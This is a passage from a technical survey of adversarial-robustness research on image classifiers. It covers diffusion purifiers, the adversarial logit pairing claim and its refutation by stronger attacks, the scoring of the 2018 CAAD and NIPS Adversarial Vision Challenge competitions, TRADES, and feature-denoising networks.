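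An attacker can compute exact gradients if the purifier has few enough steps. *Keep It Real* (2025) differentiated through all nine steps of one diffusion purifier. The attack succeeded, but it started from only 64 correctly classified images and took two days on two Nvidia A100 processors. The purifier's outputs also varied so much that the classifier sometimes misclassified images it had classified correctly before, which makes it harder to tell how much damage the attack did. *NADD* uses a 38-step model on ImageNet so that its tests can include the full gradient, and it averages over 20 random draws. If every draw runs through all 38 steps, a single attack step takes 760 forward and 760 backward passes through the denoiser.

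The extra computation needed for an attack may deter some attackers, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) do not count it as robustness. They consider two defenses equally robust if they fail equally often, even if one takes ten times as long to attack. DiffPure's vulnerability to transfer attacks also suggests that white-box tests overstate its robustness. This resembles the second warning sign, although the two kinds of test do not necessarily use the same budget.

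*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) describes a more thorough test, though on web pages that AI agents read rather than on ImageNet. Its attack passes the exact gradient through every denoising step and uses BPDA only for JPEG compression. To save memory, it stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others. The paper also checks the attack itself by continuing it to 180 iterations. This lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, so the second had looked more robust than it was.

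The other check raised the perturbation limit to 128 out of 255. Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing at that limit, but the two purifiers kept 30% and 35% accuracy. The check covered only ten pages, and guessing may score fairly well on some of them. If that doesn't explain the result, the attack was still missing adversarial examples, even with exact gradients.

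## Adversarial logit pairing, 2018

The multi-step (PGD) adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues had survived the attacks of early 2018 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had noted that nobody had shown it to work on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan and colleagues claimed to be the first to use PGD adversarial training at ImageNet scale. They also claimed that a new loss term raised the best white-box accuracy from 1.5% to 27.9%, but this claim has held up much less well than the first.

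### Training on 53 machines

Kannan and colleagues made multi-step training fast enough for ImageNet by spreading the work over 53 machines, each with one Nvidia P100 processor. Each machine handled 32 images at a time. Each update combined the gradients from 50 machines, for an effective batch of 1,600 images, and the other three machines were spares. They trained an Inception v3 network, which made the results comparable with those of 2016, and training took about six days.

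The machines waited for one another before each update. When the team let them update the network independently, some gradients were computed from outdated parameters and training converged poorly.

Unlike Mądry and colleagues, they used clean images for half of the training data, which worked better in their tests than the pure min-max version, and they trained against targeted attacks.

### The pairing loss

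Ordinary adversarial training gives a photograph of a cat and its attacked version the same label. Nothing tells the network that the two images show the same cat. Adversarial logit pairing adds a penalty when their logits differ:

Loss = J + λ · (1/m) · Σᵢ ‖f(xᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ)‖²

J is the usual adversarial training loss on both clean and adversarial images, f(x) stands for the logits of image x, m is the number of pairs, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

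For example, a network with the classes cat, dog and car might output the logits (5, 2, 1) for a photograph of a cat and (3, 4, 1) for the attacked version, which it therefore misclassifies as a dog. The differences between the logits are 2, −2 and 0, and their squares add up to 8. With λ = 0.5, the penalty adds 4 to the loss. The cross-entropy losses of the two images total only about 1.4, so the penalty makes up most of the loss.

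Training is meant to reduce the loss by moving the attacked image's logits back toward (5, 2, 1). But the network can also reduce it by halving all its logits, to (2.5, 1, 0.5) for the clean image and (1.5, 2, 0.5) for the attacked one. The squared difference then falls from 8 to 2 and the cross-entropy stays at about 1.4, so the total loss drops from 5.4 to 2.4 even though the network still classifies the attacked cat as a dog.

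The penalty also applies to logit differences that don't affect the predicted probabilities. The logits (5, 2, 1) and (4, 1, 0) give identical probabilities, yet their squared difference is 3. Kannan and colleagues thought this might help explain why logit pairing did better on MNIST than virtual adversarial training, a related method that compares probabilities.

### Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing

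Clean logit pairing applies the same penalty to two randomly chosen clean images, which usually belong to different classes. It needs no attacks during training, so it adds almost no computation. Kannan and colleagues introduced it as a control to measure the effect of the penalty alone.

If an image of a cat has the logits (5, 2, 1) and an image of a dog has (2, 5, 1), the squared difference between them is 18. Making the logits match would leave the classifier unable to tell the two images apart, but halving them reduces the difference to 4.5 and keeps both classifications correct. The team suspected that the network was simply learning smaller logits, so they also tried penalizing large logits directly, a method they called logit squeezing.

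Both methods did surprisingly well. On MNIST, squeezing combined with Gaussian noise during training gave 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for multi-step adversarial training and about 25% for noise alone. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, clean pairing reached 39.1% and adversarial training 44.4%. Kannan and colleagues hoped these results pointed to "essentially free" defenses. A problem with the test could equally explain them, since neither method trains on adversarial examples. The paper reports no ImageNet results for either method.

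### 27.9% under a ten-step attack

For ImageNet, the team tried eight kinds of targeted attack and reported the lowest accuracy across them. The attacks took at most ten steps, with a step size of at most 2 and a budget of at most 16.

| Training | White-box, top-1 | White-box, top-5 | Transfer, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 4.4% | – |
| Ensemble (2017) | 1.3% | 6.5% | 47.1% |
| Single-step (2016) | 1.5% | 5.5% | – |
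| Multi-step | 3.9% | 10.3% | 36.5% |
| Multi-step with adversarial pairing | 27.9% | 55.4% | 46.7% |

Accuracy on clean images fell slightly, to 72%. A 101-layer ResNet with pairing reached 30.2% accuracy under white-box attack, slightly better than Inception v3. The same architecture with label smoothing reached only 1.6%.

Most of the gain in this table comes from the pairing term, which is odd because multi-step training was the one method known to work on smaller datasets. Multi-step training added 2.4 points to the 2016 result, and the pairing term added another 24. Kannan and colleagues suggested that pairing steers the network toward meaningful features, such as the position of a cat's ears. A weak attack would explain the 24-point gain just as well. Ten steps of 2 can move a pixel value by at most 20 units, but the permitted range is 32 units wide, so an attack that starts at one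 end of the range cannot reach the other. The team cautioned that they had no proof of robustness and that someone might develop attacks against their work.

### A thousand steps

A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, started from the code and trained networks that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps in that code from 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps, or until it converged.

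At ε = 16, the network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the attacker's randomly chosen target class. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

They attacked a 50-layer ResNet for 64 × 64-pixel ImageNet images, according to *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, the code they published with the paper. The 27.9% figure came from a different architecture, Inception v3.

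They also plotted the loss around individual test images, with one axis following the sign of the gradient and the other a random vector of +1s and −1s. The paired network's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, with a dip close to the image. Attacks on the paired network needed more steps to succeed, but at ε = 16 both networks ended up at roughly 0% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the design. Mądry and colleagues' objective trains only on the worst perturbation the attacker can find, whereas pairing includes a loss on clean images. The training attacks were also targeted, so the inner maximization differed from the one in the min-max problem.

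They objected to the threat model because the evaluation used targeted attacks. Kannan and colleagues had followed Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, who recommended targeted attacks on ImageNet. But that advice was meant for people attacking defenses, and targeted attacks are easier for a defense to withstand. Athalye co-wrote both papers, which gives this reading of the advice some credibility.

### How smaller logits can mislead an attack

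A penalty on logits can change the loss an attacker optimizes without moving the decision boundary. In a two-class network, let the margin z be the correct class's logit minus the other logit. The network is wrong when z is negative, and the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)).

Dividing every logit by ten divides the margin by ten. The boundary stays at z = 0, so exactly the same images fool the network, but the loss becomes much flatter. A change to an image that moved the original margin from 4 to −4 raised the loss by 4 before the division and raises it by 0.4 after.

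Flattening makes small irregularities matter more, though it should not stop PGD by itself, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. Suppose the original margin is 4 and shrinks by 0.5 for each unit the attacker moves, so the boundary is 8 units away. In the squeezed network, the margin starts at 0.4 and shrinks by 0.05 per unit, so the boundary is still at 8. Suppose both margins also have a ripple over the first few units, with slopes of up to 0.15 in either direction. The total slope in the original network stays between −0.65 and −0.35, so the margin keeps shrinking and the attack continues. In the squeezed network it varies between −0.20 and +0.10, so an attack with small steps gets stuck at the first local minimum, far from the boundary.

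Adversarial pairing may even reward such ripples. If the training attack gets stuck close to the clean image, the two sets of logits are almost equal and the penalty nearly disappears. This would be a multi-step version of the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues found in single-step training.

Related work on label smoothing fits this account. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) explains that smoothed labels train a network to give less confident answers, which forces the gaps between logits to be small. In *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019), label smoothing alone made a network look nearly as robust under ten-step PGD as adversarial training did. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) cites several studies in which smoothing obscured the gradients and protected against only a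 small set of attacks.

### Many restarts

An attacker can escape a dip by taking larger steps or by starting somewhere else. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) did both in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They searched for the best step size and number of steps, then repeated the attack from many random starts and counted an image as broken if any run fooled the model.

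On MNIST they used up to 10,000 starts, and for some images only a few of them led to an adversarial example. If one run in 1,000 succeeds, 10,000 runs will almost certainly find an example that a single run would almost certainly miss. The accuracy of logit squeezing fell from 70.6% under the standard attack to 5.0% with many starts, and that of clean pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%. An attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, run from one start, reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing only to 54.1%, so avoiding the exact gradient evidently did not make restarts unnecessary.

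The team also ran targeted attacks at ε = 16 on 1,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. In the table, "half" and "all" refer to the share of training images that were adversarial.

| Training | Clean | 10 steps, 1 start | 400 steps, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Clean logit pairing | 48.5% | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| Logit squeezing | 49.4% | 12.8% | 0.8% |
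| Adversarial pairing, none | 53.5% | 17.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial pairing, none (released network) | 72.0% | 31.8% | 3.6% |
| Half | 46.3% | 25.1% | 9.4% |
| Half, with adversarial pairing | 45.2% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| All | 41.2% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| All, with adversarial pairing | 37.0% | 25.4% | 16.5% |

The released network came from Kannan and colleagues, who had first trained it on the full ImageNet. It scores highest under the ten-step attack but lower than all four adversarially trained networks under the stronger attack, so the ten-step attack ranked the defenses incorrectly.

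Pairing seems to help by about four points when half the labeled images are adversarial. When all of them are adversarial, the gain is only 0.2 points, or two images out of 1,000, and clean accuracy drops by 4.2 points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adversarial pairing still gave some robustness without labeled adversarial images. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell how much of pairing's advantage over plain adversarial training was real and how much came from a distorted loss surface.

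### The reply, and what survived

Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the attack in private correspondence with Engstrom and colleagues, but said the figures in their paper came from different networks, which they had not released and were still investigating. Engstrom and colleagues had therefore refuted the claim for the released network, but outsiders could not run the same test on the one that scored 27.9%.

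The two networks may have differed in training as well as architecture. According to Mosbach and colleagues, the network Engstrom's team attacked was trained to label only clean images, and adversarial images entered its training only through the pairing term. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* mainly recommended combining pairing with training on labeled adversarial images. In the Tiny ImageNet tests, that combination lost about half its accuracy under the strongest attack, while the version without labeled adversarial images lost nearly all of it. The original network might have kept some accuracy under a stronger attack, but a score against a ten-step attack is no evidence of how much.

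Later experiments make a 24-point gain from pairing hard to believe. When Xie and Yuille added pairing to their ImageNet training with mixed batches, accuracy under their 2,000-step attack rose only from 20.9% to 23.0%. When they used separate normalization for clean and adversarial images, pairing lowered accuracy from 38.3% to 35.3%. They attributed their higher scores than those in both 2018 papers mainly to different training settings. On CIFAR-10, *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that logit penalties without adversarial training left 0% accuracy under a strong targeted attack, though they could improve an adversarially trained network.

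None of this counts against multi-step training on ImageNet, which Kannan and colleagues had shown could converge, although their 3.9% accuracy made it look hardly worth the computation. Later that year, *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) reported 49.7% accuracy under a ten-step attack with multi-step training alone, and 55.7% with a changed architecture as well.

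It is unclear whether *Adversarial Logit Pairing* was published at a conference. The feature denoising paper cites it as a NIPS 2018 paper, while Engstrom and colleagues and Mosbach and colleagues cite it as a preprint. Kurakin and Goodfellow later co-wrote evaluation guidelines with Carlini and colleagues. The guidelines cite Engstrom's paper in a warning that attacks with very few steps take much more care to get right.

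## Two competitions with stricter scoring, 2018

In the 2017 contest, a defense could fail completely against a few attacks and still come first, because its score was averaged across attacks. Two competitions in 2018 prevented this by scoring each defense only against the most effective attack for each image.

### CAAD 2018

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD) 2018 succeeded the 2017 contest. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, launched it, and GeekPwn, a hacking contest in Shanghai, ran it. According to GeekPwn (2018), nearly a hundred teams competed online over several months for $100,000 in prizes.

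Sharma and colleagues, who won both attack tracks and came third in defense, describe the rules as nearly identical to those of 2017. The competition again had three tracks, for untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defenses. Teams had 1,000 images for development, and attackers still could not query the defenses. Because the 2017 rules had required teams to publish their code, everyone could build on the earlier entries.

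The time limit was shorter, and the perturbation budget was now fixed at ε = 32, twice the 2017 maximum. The defense track also had a new scoring rule, which Xie and colleagues named "all-or-nothing" in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*.

### How a 90% average becomes zero

Under all-or-nothing scoring, an image counts as correct only if the defense correctly classifies every attacked version of it. In the notation of the 2017 scores:

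all-or-nothing(d) = (1 / N) · Σₖ minₐ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

The 2017 worst-case score is based on the single attack that does the most damage overall. Here the minimum is inside the sum, so the attack that determines the score can differ from image to image. The table shows a made-up defense against ten attacks on five images, where ✓ marks a correct answer.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Counts as correct |
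|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | No |
| B | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | No |
| C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | No |
| D | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | No |
| E | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | No |

The defense gives 45 correct answers out of 50, so its average is 90%. Its worst-case score is 80%, because no attack fools it on more than one image. Its all-or-nothing score is zero. With 48 attacks, the number in the CAAD final, a defense could average 97.9% and still have an all-or-nothing score of zero.

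For any fixed set of attacks and images, the scores therefore line up as follows:

true robust accuracy ≤ all-or-nothing ≤ worst case ≤ average

Adding a weak attack raises the average but can never raise the all-or-nothing score.

### The 2017 winner under the new rule

Xie and colleagues re-scored TSAIL's winning defense from 2017 on ImageNet validation images, using the five best attacks of that year at ε = 32. Its accuracy was 0.04%, or about 20 images in the full set of 50,000. Without the two most effective attacks, one by Preferred Networks and one by a participant called toshi-k, the defense scored 13.4%.

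The scoring rule explains only part of the fall from 95.3%. The budget was also at least twice as large as any used in the defense's training or against it in 2017, the validation images are harder than the contest's, and the dozens of weak attacks that had raised the average were gone. But the defense would have scored badly under this rule in 2017 too, because its all-or-nothing score could not have been higher than its worst-case score of 11.8%.

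### 50.6%, 40.8% and the rest

More than 20 defenses entered the CAAD final, where each faced 48 attacks on a secret set of images similar to ImageNet. The winning entry, from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University, was a single network with denoising blocks, trained adversarially with multi-step attacks. It scored 50.6%, and TSAIL came second with 40.8%. Every other team scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%.

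The report by Sharma and colleagues suggests why the field fell so far behind. They considered adversarial training on ImageNet impractical because of the computation it required, so they put input-cleaning steps in front of public networks that attackers also had.

Their main idea was to keep only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, which leaves the four levels 0, 64, 128 and 192. They then passed the image to all five publicly released adversarially trained networks. They reasoned that this rounding would remove any perturbation of up to 32 units, but an attacker can raise a value of 100 to 132, which moves it from level 64 to level 128. An attacker can push any value from 32 to 223 across a threshold in this way, which changes the rounded value by 64.

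They also tried a stronger version of the iyswim defense, which deleted a random tenth of the pixels and filled the gaps by smoothing. Their final entry added random noise to the two-bit defense and ignored the answer "jigsaw puzzle", which their own attack network tended to produce. The table gives accuracy on the 1,000 development images.

| Defense | Clean | FGSM | Momentum, eight networks | Their attack network |
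|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 77.8% | 53.8% | 39.2% | 33.3% |
| Two bits | 89.3% | 73.3% | 39.6% | 2.0% |
| Two bits and noise | 85.1% | 63.1% | 44.2% | 23.8% |
| Final entry | 85.1% | 63.1% | 44.2% | 42.0% |

They preferred the two-bit defense to random deletion because it did better on clean images and against weak attacks. That makes sense when the score is an average, but all-or-nothing scoring gives little credit for resisting weak attacks. Their final entry scored at least 42% against each attack they tried, but under 10% in the contest.

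Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018), in *Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network*, trained an attack network on Inception v3 alone and added random noise to its outputs during training. At ε = 16, the network changed the predictions of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 on 83% of images, compared with 13% for the momentum attack. They report placing second and third in the untargeted track, but GeekPwn lists other teams.

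### A thousand queries per image

The Adversarial Vision Challenge at NIPS 2018 gave attackers access to the model they were attacking. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in their proposal, *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, that generic transferred examples are much easier to resist than attacks made for a particular model. Kurakin, an organizer of the 2017 contest, co-wrote the proposal.

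For each test image, an attack could query the model with up to 1,000 images it generated and receive the label for each. The organizers withheld probabilities and gradients because they considered them too easy to mask. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020) describe the rules and results in a book chapter, also called *Adversarial Vision Challenge*.

Models had to be deterministic, so that the same image always got the same label. This ruled out defenses such as random resizing. Models also had to be stateless, because a model that stored the clean image from an early query could use it to detect altered copies later.

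The contest used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, each 64 pixels on a side. The organizers thought full ImageNet would need too much computing power and exclude many teams, while CIFAR-10 images were often too small even for people to recognize. A Tiny ImageNet image has 12,288 pixel values, compared with about 268,000 for an input to Inception v3. Because Tiny ImageNet has fewer pixels per image and a fifth of the classes, the results are weak evidence of how robust the same methods would be on full ImageNet.

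Even so, testing took a lot of computing time. Running 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 images would take two billion queries and up to 925 days on one graphics processor. The organizers cut this to at most 82 days by testing every pair on ten images, dropping the worse half of the entries, and repeating with more images. A good entry could drop out through bad luck on the first ten images. Finally, the organizers ranked the remaining entries on 500 secret images.

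### Scoring by the smallest successful perturbation

The contest set no perturbation budget. Instead, each attack looked for the smallest change that would fool the model, measured by the L2 or Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. For each image, the organizers took the smallest distance that any of the five best untargeted attacks achieved. The model's score was the median over all images:

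score(m) = medianₛ [ minₐ ‖a(s, m) − s‖₂ ]

Here s is a clean image and a(s, m) is the version that attack a produces against model m. According to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, if the model misclassified a clean image, the distance for that image was zero. A failed attack counted as if it had produced a uniform gray image.

Suppose a model faces five attacks on five images, with these made-up distances:

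| Image | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Attack 4 | Attack 5 | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| B (misclassified when clean) | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| C | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| D | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| E | 9.5 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 7.8 |

The smallest distances, in order, are 0, 0.6, 1.4, 2.2 and 7.8, so the score is the median, 1.4. The mean would be 2.4, mainly because of image E. Making image E twice as hard to attack would raise the mean but not the median. A model that misclassified three of the five clean images would score zero, however robust it was on the other two.

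These distances also give an all-or-nothing score for any L2 budget. With a budget of 1, images A, C and E survive all five attacks, so the score is 60%. With a budget of 2, only C and E survive, so the score is 40%. The median is roughly the budget at which at least one attack succeeds on half of the images.

### TRADES and the other robust models

The three tracks drew well over 3,000 submissions, from 352 participants in defense, 96 in untargeted attacks and 63 in targeted attacks. Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, won the defense track with a training method called TRADES. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from a simple identity:

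robust error = natural error + boundary error

An attacker can get a wrong answer on an image either because the model already misclassifies it, or because the model classifies it correctly but a decision boundary lies within the budget. TRADES has one loss term for each case:

minimize E [ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

Here f(x) is the model's output probabilities for image x, and x′ is any permitted altered version of x. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalizes the largest difference the attack can find between the model's outputs on the clean image and on an altered one, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image. A larger 1/λ puts more weight on robustness.

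Adversarial logit pairing also penalizes disagreement between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images, but its attack is designed to raise the classification loss, and a separate term compares the logits. In TRADES, the attack maximizes the same disagreement that training minimizes. The attack has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the image, because at the clean image the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero.

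On CIFAR-10 at ε ≈ 8, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased a small network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% but lowered its clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Under the same attack, a larger network reached 56.6% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. The larger network's accuracy was still 56.4% under 1,000 steps, so the longer attack did not cause the kind of collapse seen with logit pairing.

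For the contest, Zhang and colleagues trained three ResNets with TRADES and added up their logits, giving the largest network half the weight. They report that their entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance. The contest score was a median, so this is not the official winning margin.

The other two leading defenses also used adversarial training. Wilson, from Tsinghua University, placed second by training on both PGD examples and examples computed on other networks, much as in ensemble adversarial training. The attack on the other networks stopped as soon as an example fooled an adversarially trained model, which gave each image a perturbation of suitable strength. Without this early stopping, the extra examples did not help. JeromeR, in third place, trained on the closest adversarial example its attack could find for each image, up to an L2 distance of 2. This closely matched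 how the contest measured robustness.

### Using queries to improve transferred examples

Estimating a gradient by changing one pixel value at a time would take more than 12,000 queries per image. Teams had only 1,000, so most of the leading ones began with a transfer attack and used the queries to improve it.

JeromeR won the untargeted track with 11 substitute networks. The attack computed two perturbations on each, then used queries to find how far it had to move the image in each direction to change the target model's prediction. It kept the shortest successful perturbation and refined it with the boundary attack, a random walk that stays among misclassified images while moving closer to the original. The team found that adversarially trained substitutes gave better directions than ordinary ones.

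The second-place untargeted attack, by Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua, reduced the search to 300 values. It drew random noise on a 10 × 10 grid, enlarged it to 40 × 40 pixels and applied it to the center of the image, where the main object usually is. It also used successful steps to choose which directions to try more often.

Petuum-CMU won the targeted track by attacking two substitute networks that it had trained with TRADES. The runner-up, ttbrunner, used two of the organizers' baseline networks, a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50, instead of training its own. It steered the boundary attack toward their gradients and toward smooth noise patterns. It chose smooth patterns because the 2017 defenses had tended to filter out fine detail.

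AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* lists median distances of 1.600 and 1.639 for the top two attacks and 2.124 for the third. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as seems likely from these numbers, a distance of 1.6 is the same as changing every value by about 3.7 units out of 255.

### What each kind of score can reveal

CAAD's score measures the share of images on which a defense withstands every available attack at a given budget. It does not measure robustness at smaller budgets, so two defenses that both score below 1% at ε = 32 could differ greatly at ε = 8. A median distance can still distinguish them because it has no fixed cutoff, but it does not show how a model does on its weakest images.

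The two scores also measure different kinds of change. On a Tiny ImageNet image, changing every value by 32 units gives an L2 distance of 13.9, more than eight times the winning attack's median. Yet a distance of 1.6 allows two pixel values to change from their minimum to their maximum, which CAAD's limit would forbid.

Letting attackers query a defense tests whether it is robust or merely unfamiliar. In a transfer contest, a team can gain by training a private network that differs from the ones attackers use. An attacker with queries can find out which examples work and adjust them to the target. However, the Adversarial Vision Challenge banned randomness, so it could not test defenses like iyswim's, which CAAD allowed.

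Neither contest gave attackers the model's gradients, so both scores may overstate robustness. Brendel and colleagues later ran four gradient-based attacks on the three leading defenses and found that they kept little of their advantage over the baselines. The CAAD winner did better but was also weaker than its contest score suggests. In a white-box test at ε = 16, half the contest's budget, Xie and colleagues measured 56.0% accuracy after ten PGD steps and 40.4% after 100. The test used different images from the contest, but one attacker with gradients apparently lowered accuracy more than the contest's 48 attackers did without them.

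## Feature denoising networks

Xie and colleagues won CAAD 2018 with a classifier that filters its internal features instead of the input image. They trained the whole network, including the filters, on attacked images. The filters made it more accurate, but most of its robustness came from the training.

Facebook AI's *New feature-level denoising model improves adversarial robustness* gives a practical motive for the work: people alter images that break the company's rules to evade its detection tools. The company released the training code and the trained networks, so other researchers could test them.

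### From small pixel changes to false activations

A convolutional network turns an image into feature maps, which are grids of numbers (activations) that record how strongly some pattern appears at each position. Each map is one channel. Xie and colleagues gave an ordinary ResNet-50 a photograph of a digital clock and a version of it attacked with PGD at ε = 16, which the network labeled "space heater". Feature maps from the middle of the network responded mainly to meaningful parts of clean photographs, but on attacked ones the same maps were also active across irrelevant regions.

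The perturbation budget limits the change to each pixel but not to the features. Each layer can amplify the disturbance it receives, as TSAIL had found when it traced leftover noise through a classifier. In later layers, activations caused by the perturbation can overwhelm those caused by the image content.

Xie and colleagues showed feature maps that look cleaner after filtering, but their case for the method rests on accuracy. They acknowledged that the noise is easy to see but hard to measure, especially when comparing networks with different architectures or training. Adding a filter and retraining changes the size and distribution of all the features. If a network learned features half as large, the measured noise would also halve, with no gain in robustness.

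### Inside a denoising block

A denoising block takes the feature maps x from one layer and passes a modified version to the next:

1. Filter x to get smoother maps y.
2. Apply a 1 × 1 convolution W to y. At each position, this replaces the channel values with learned weighted sums of those values.
3. Add the result to the original maps.

output = x + W · y

The third step is a skip connection, which keeps the original detail available because filtering can remove useful detail along with noise. The convolution learns how much weight to give the filtered version.

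The best filter was non-local means, a method from photo editing that averages each position with similar positions anywhere in the image:

yᵢ = (1/C) · Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ holds all the channel values at position i, f measures how similar two positions are, and C sets the scale. In the Gaussian form,

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp( θ(xᵢ) · φ(xⱼ) / √d )

where d is the number of channels, and θ and φ are learned 1 × 1 convolutions that transform the features before the comparison. C is the sum of f over all positions j, so the weights add up to 1. Transformers compute their self-attention weights the same way, but they then average a transformed version of the features. The denoising block averages the features themselves, so each channel keeps its meaning.

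For a small example, take three positions and two channels, one that responds to clocks and one that responds to wallpaper. Position A is on the clock and has the values (3, 0). Position B is on the wallpaper and has (0, 3). Position C is also on the wallpaper but has (1, 3), where the 1 is a false clock activation. Without the learned transformations, the filter processes C as follows:

1. Multiply C's values by those of each position and add them up. This gives 3 for A, 9 for B and 10 for C itself.
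2. Divide by √2, which gives 2.12, 6.36 and 7.07.
3. Take exponentials, which gives about 8, 581 and 1,177.
4. Divide by their total, 1,766. The weights are 0.005, 0.329 and 0.667.
5. Average the clock channel: 0.005 × 3 + 0.329 × 0 + 0.667 × 1 = 0.68. The wallpaper channel comes to 2.99.

The false clock activation falls from 1 to 0.68, mostly because B resembles C and has no such activation. The same calculation for A gives (2.97, 0.05), so the real clock activation hardly changes.

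The skip connection then adds back some of the noise. If the 1 × 1 convolution left y unchanged, the block's output at C would be (1 + 0.68, 3 + 2.99) = (1.68, 5.99). The false activation would be 28% of the true one, down from 33%, so the block reduces the relative noise but doesn't remove it.

The dot-product form drops the exponential and the learned transformations, setting f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = xᵢ · xⱼ and dividing by the number of positions. In the example, the weights for C become 1, 3 and 3.33. They add up to 7.33, so the output grows to about (6.3, 19). The false activation is still a third of the true one, because the clock position now has more weight. A real feature map has many more positions to average over, and Xie and colleagues judged by eye that this form also suppresses noise.

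### Simpler filters

Xie and colleagues also tried three filters that use only a 3 × 3 neighborhood. The mean filter gives all nine values equal weight, and the median filter takes the middle value in each channel. The bilateral filter computes the same kind of similarity-weighted average as non-local means, but only over the neighborhood.

Suppose a false activation of 10 appears among eight values of 1. The mean is 2 and the median is 1, so a median filter removes the spike while a mean filter spreads it out. At the edge of an object, a neighborhood might contain six values of 8 and three of 0. The mean is 5.3, which blurs the edge, but the median is 8, which preserves it. A bilateral filter can also preserve the edge by giving more weight to values close to the one at the center.

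But if an attack raises a whole patch of a feature map, a 3 × 3 neighborhood may contain no clean values. Non-local means can still draw on similar positions elsewhere in the image, but it requires more computation. For a 224 × 224 input, the first of a ResNet's four stages has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, so a block there computes about 9.8 million weights. The team normally used only four blocks, one at the end of each stage.

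### The training recipe

For each batch, Xie and colleagues ran a 30-step targeted PGD attack at ε = 16, with a step size of 1 and randomly chosen target classes. The attack started from random points within ε of the clean images for 80% of the batches and from the clean images themselves for the rest. They updated the network only on the attacked images, whereas Kannan and colleagues had mixed in clean ones.

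Xie et al. trained their networks on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs, with 32 images on each (4,096 per update), for 110 passes through the training set. They divided the learning rate by 10 after 35, 70 and 95 passes and used label smoothing of 0.1. Without denoising blocks, training took about 38 hours for a 101-layer ResNet and 52 hours for a 152-layer one.

The 110 passes over the training set presented about 141 million images, counting repeats, so the attacks took about 4.2 billion forward and backward passes. That is nearly as many as a 20-step attack would have added to the 2016 training. For ResNet-152, the whole training run used about 6,700 processor-hours.

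### How much the blocks added

Xie and colleagues tested the networks on all 50,000 validation images at ε = 16, using targeted PGD with random starts and up to 2,000 steps. FGSM, its iterative version and the momentum attack were weaker. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-152 after adversarial training.

| Test | No blocks | Four blocks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 62.3% | 65.3% | +3.0 |
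| 10 PGD steps | 52.5% | 55.7% | +3.2 |
| 2,000 PGD steps | 39.2% | 42.6% | +3.4 |

The 2,000-step results are more informative than the ten-step results because ten steps of 1.6 units each were too few to cross the whole permitted range. Ten steps were also too few in the logit pairing tests. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps made the attack only slightly stronger.

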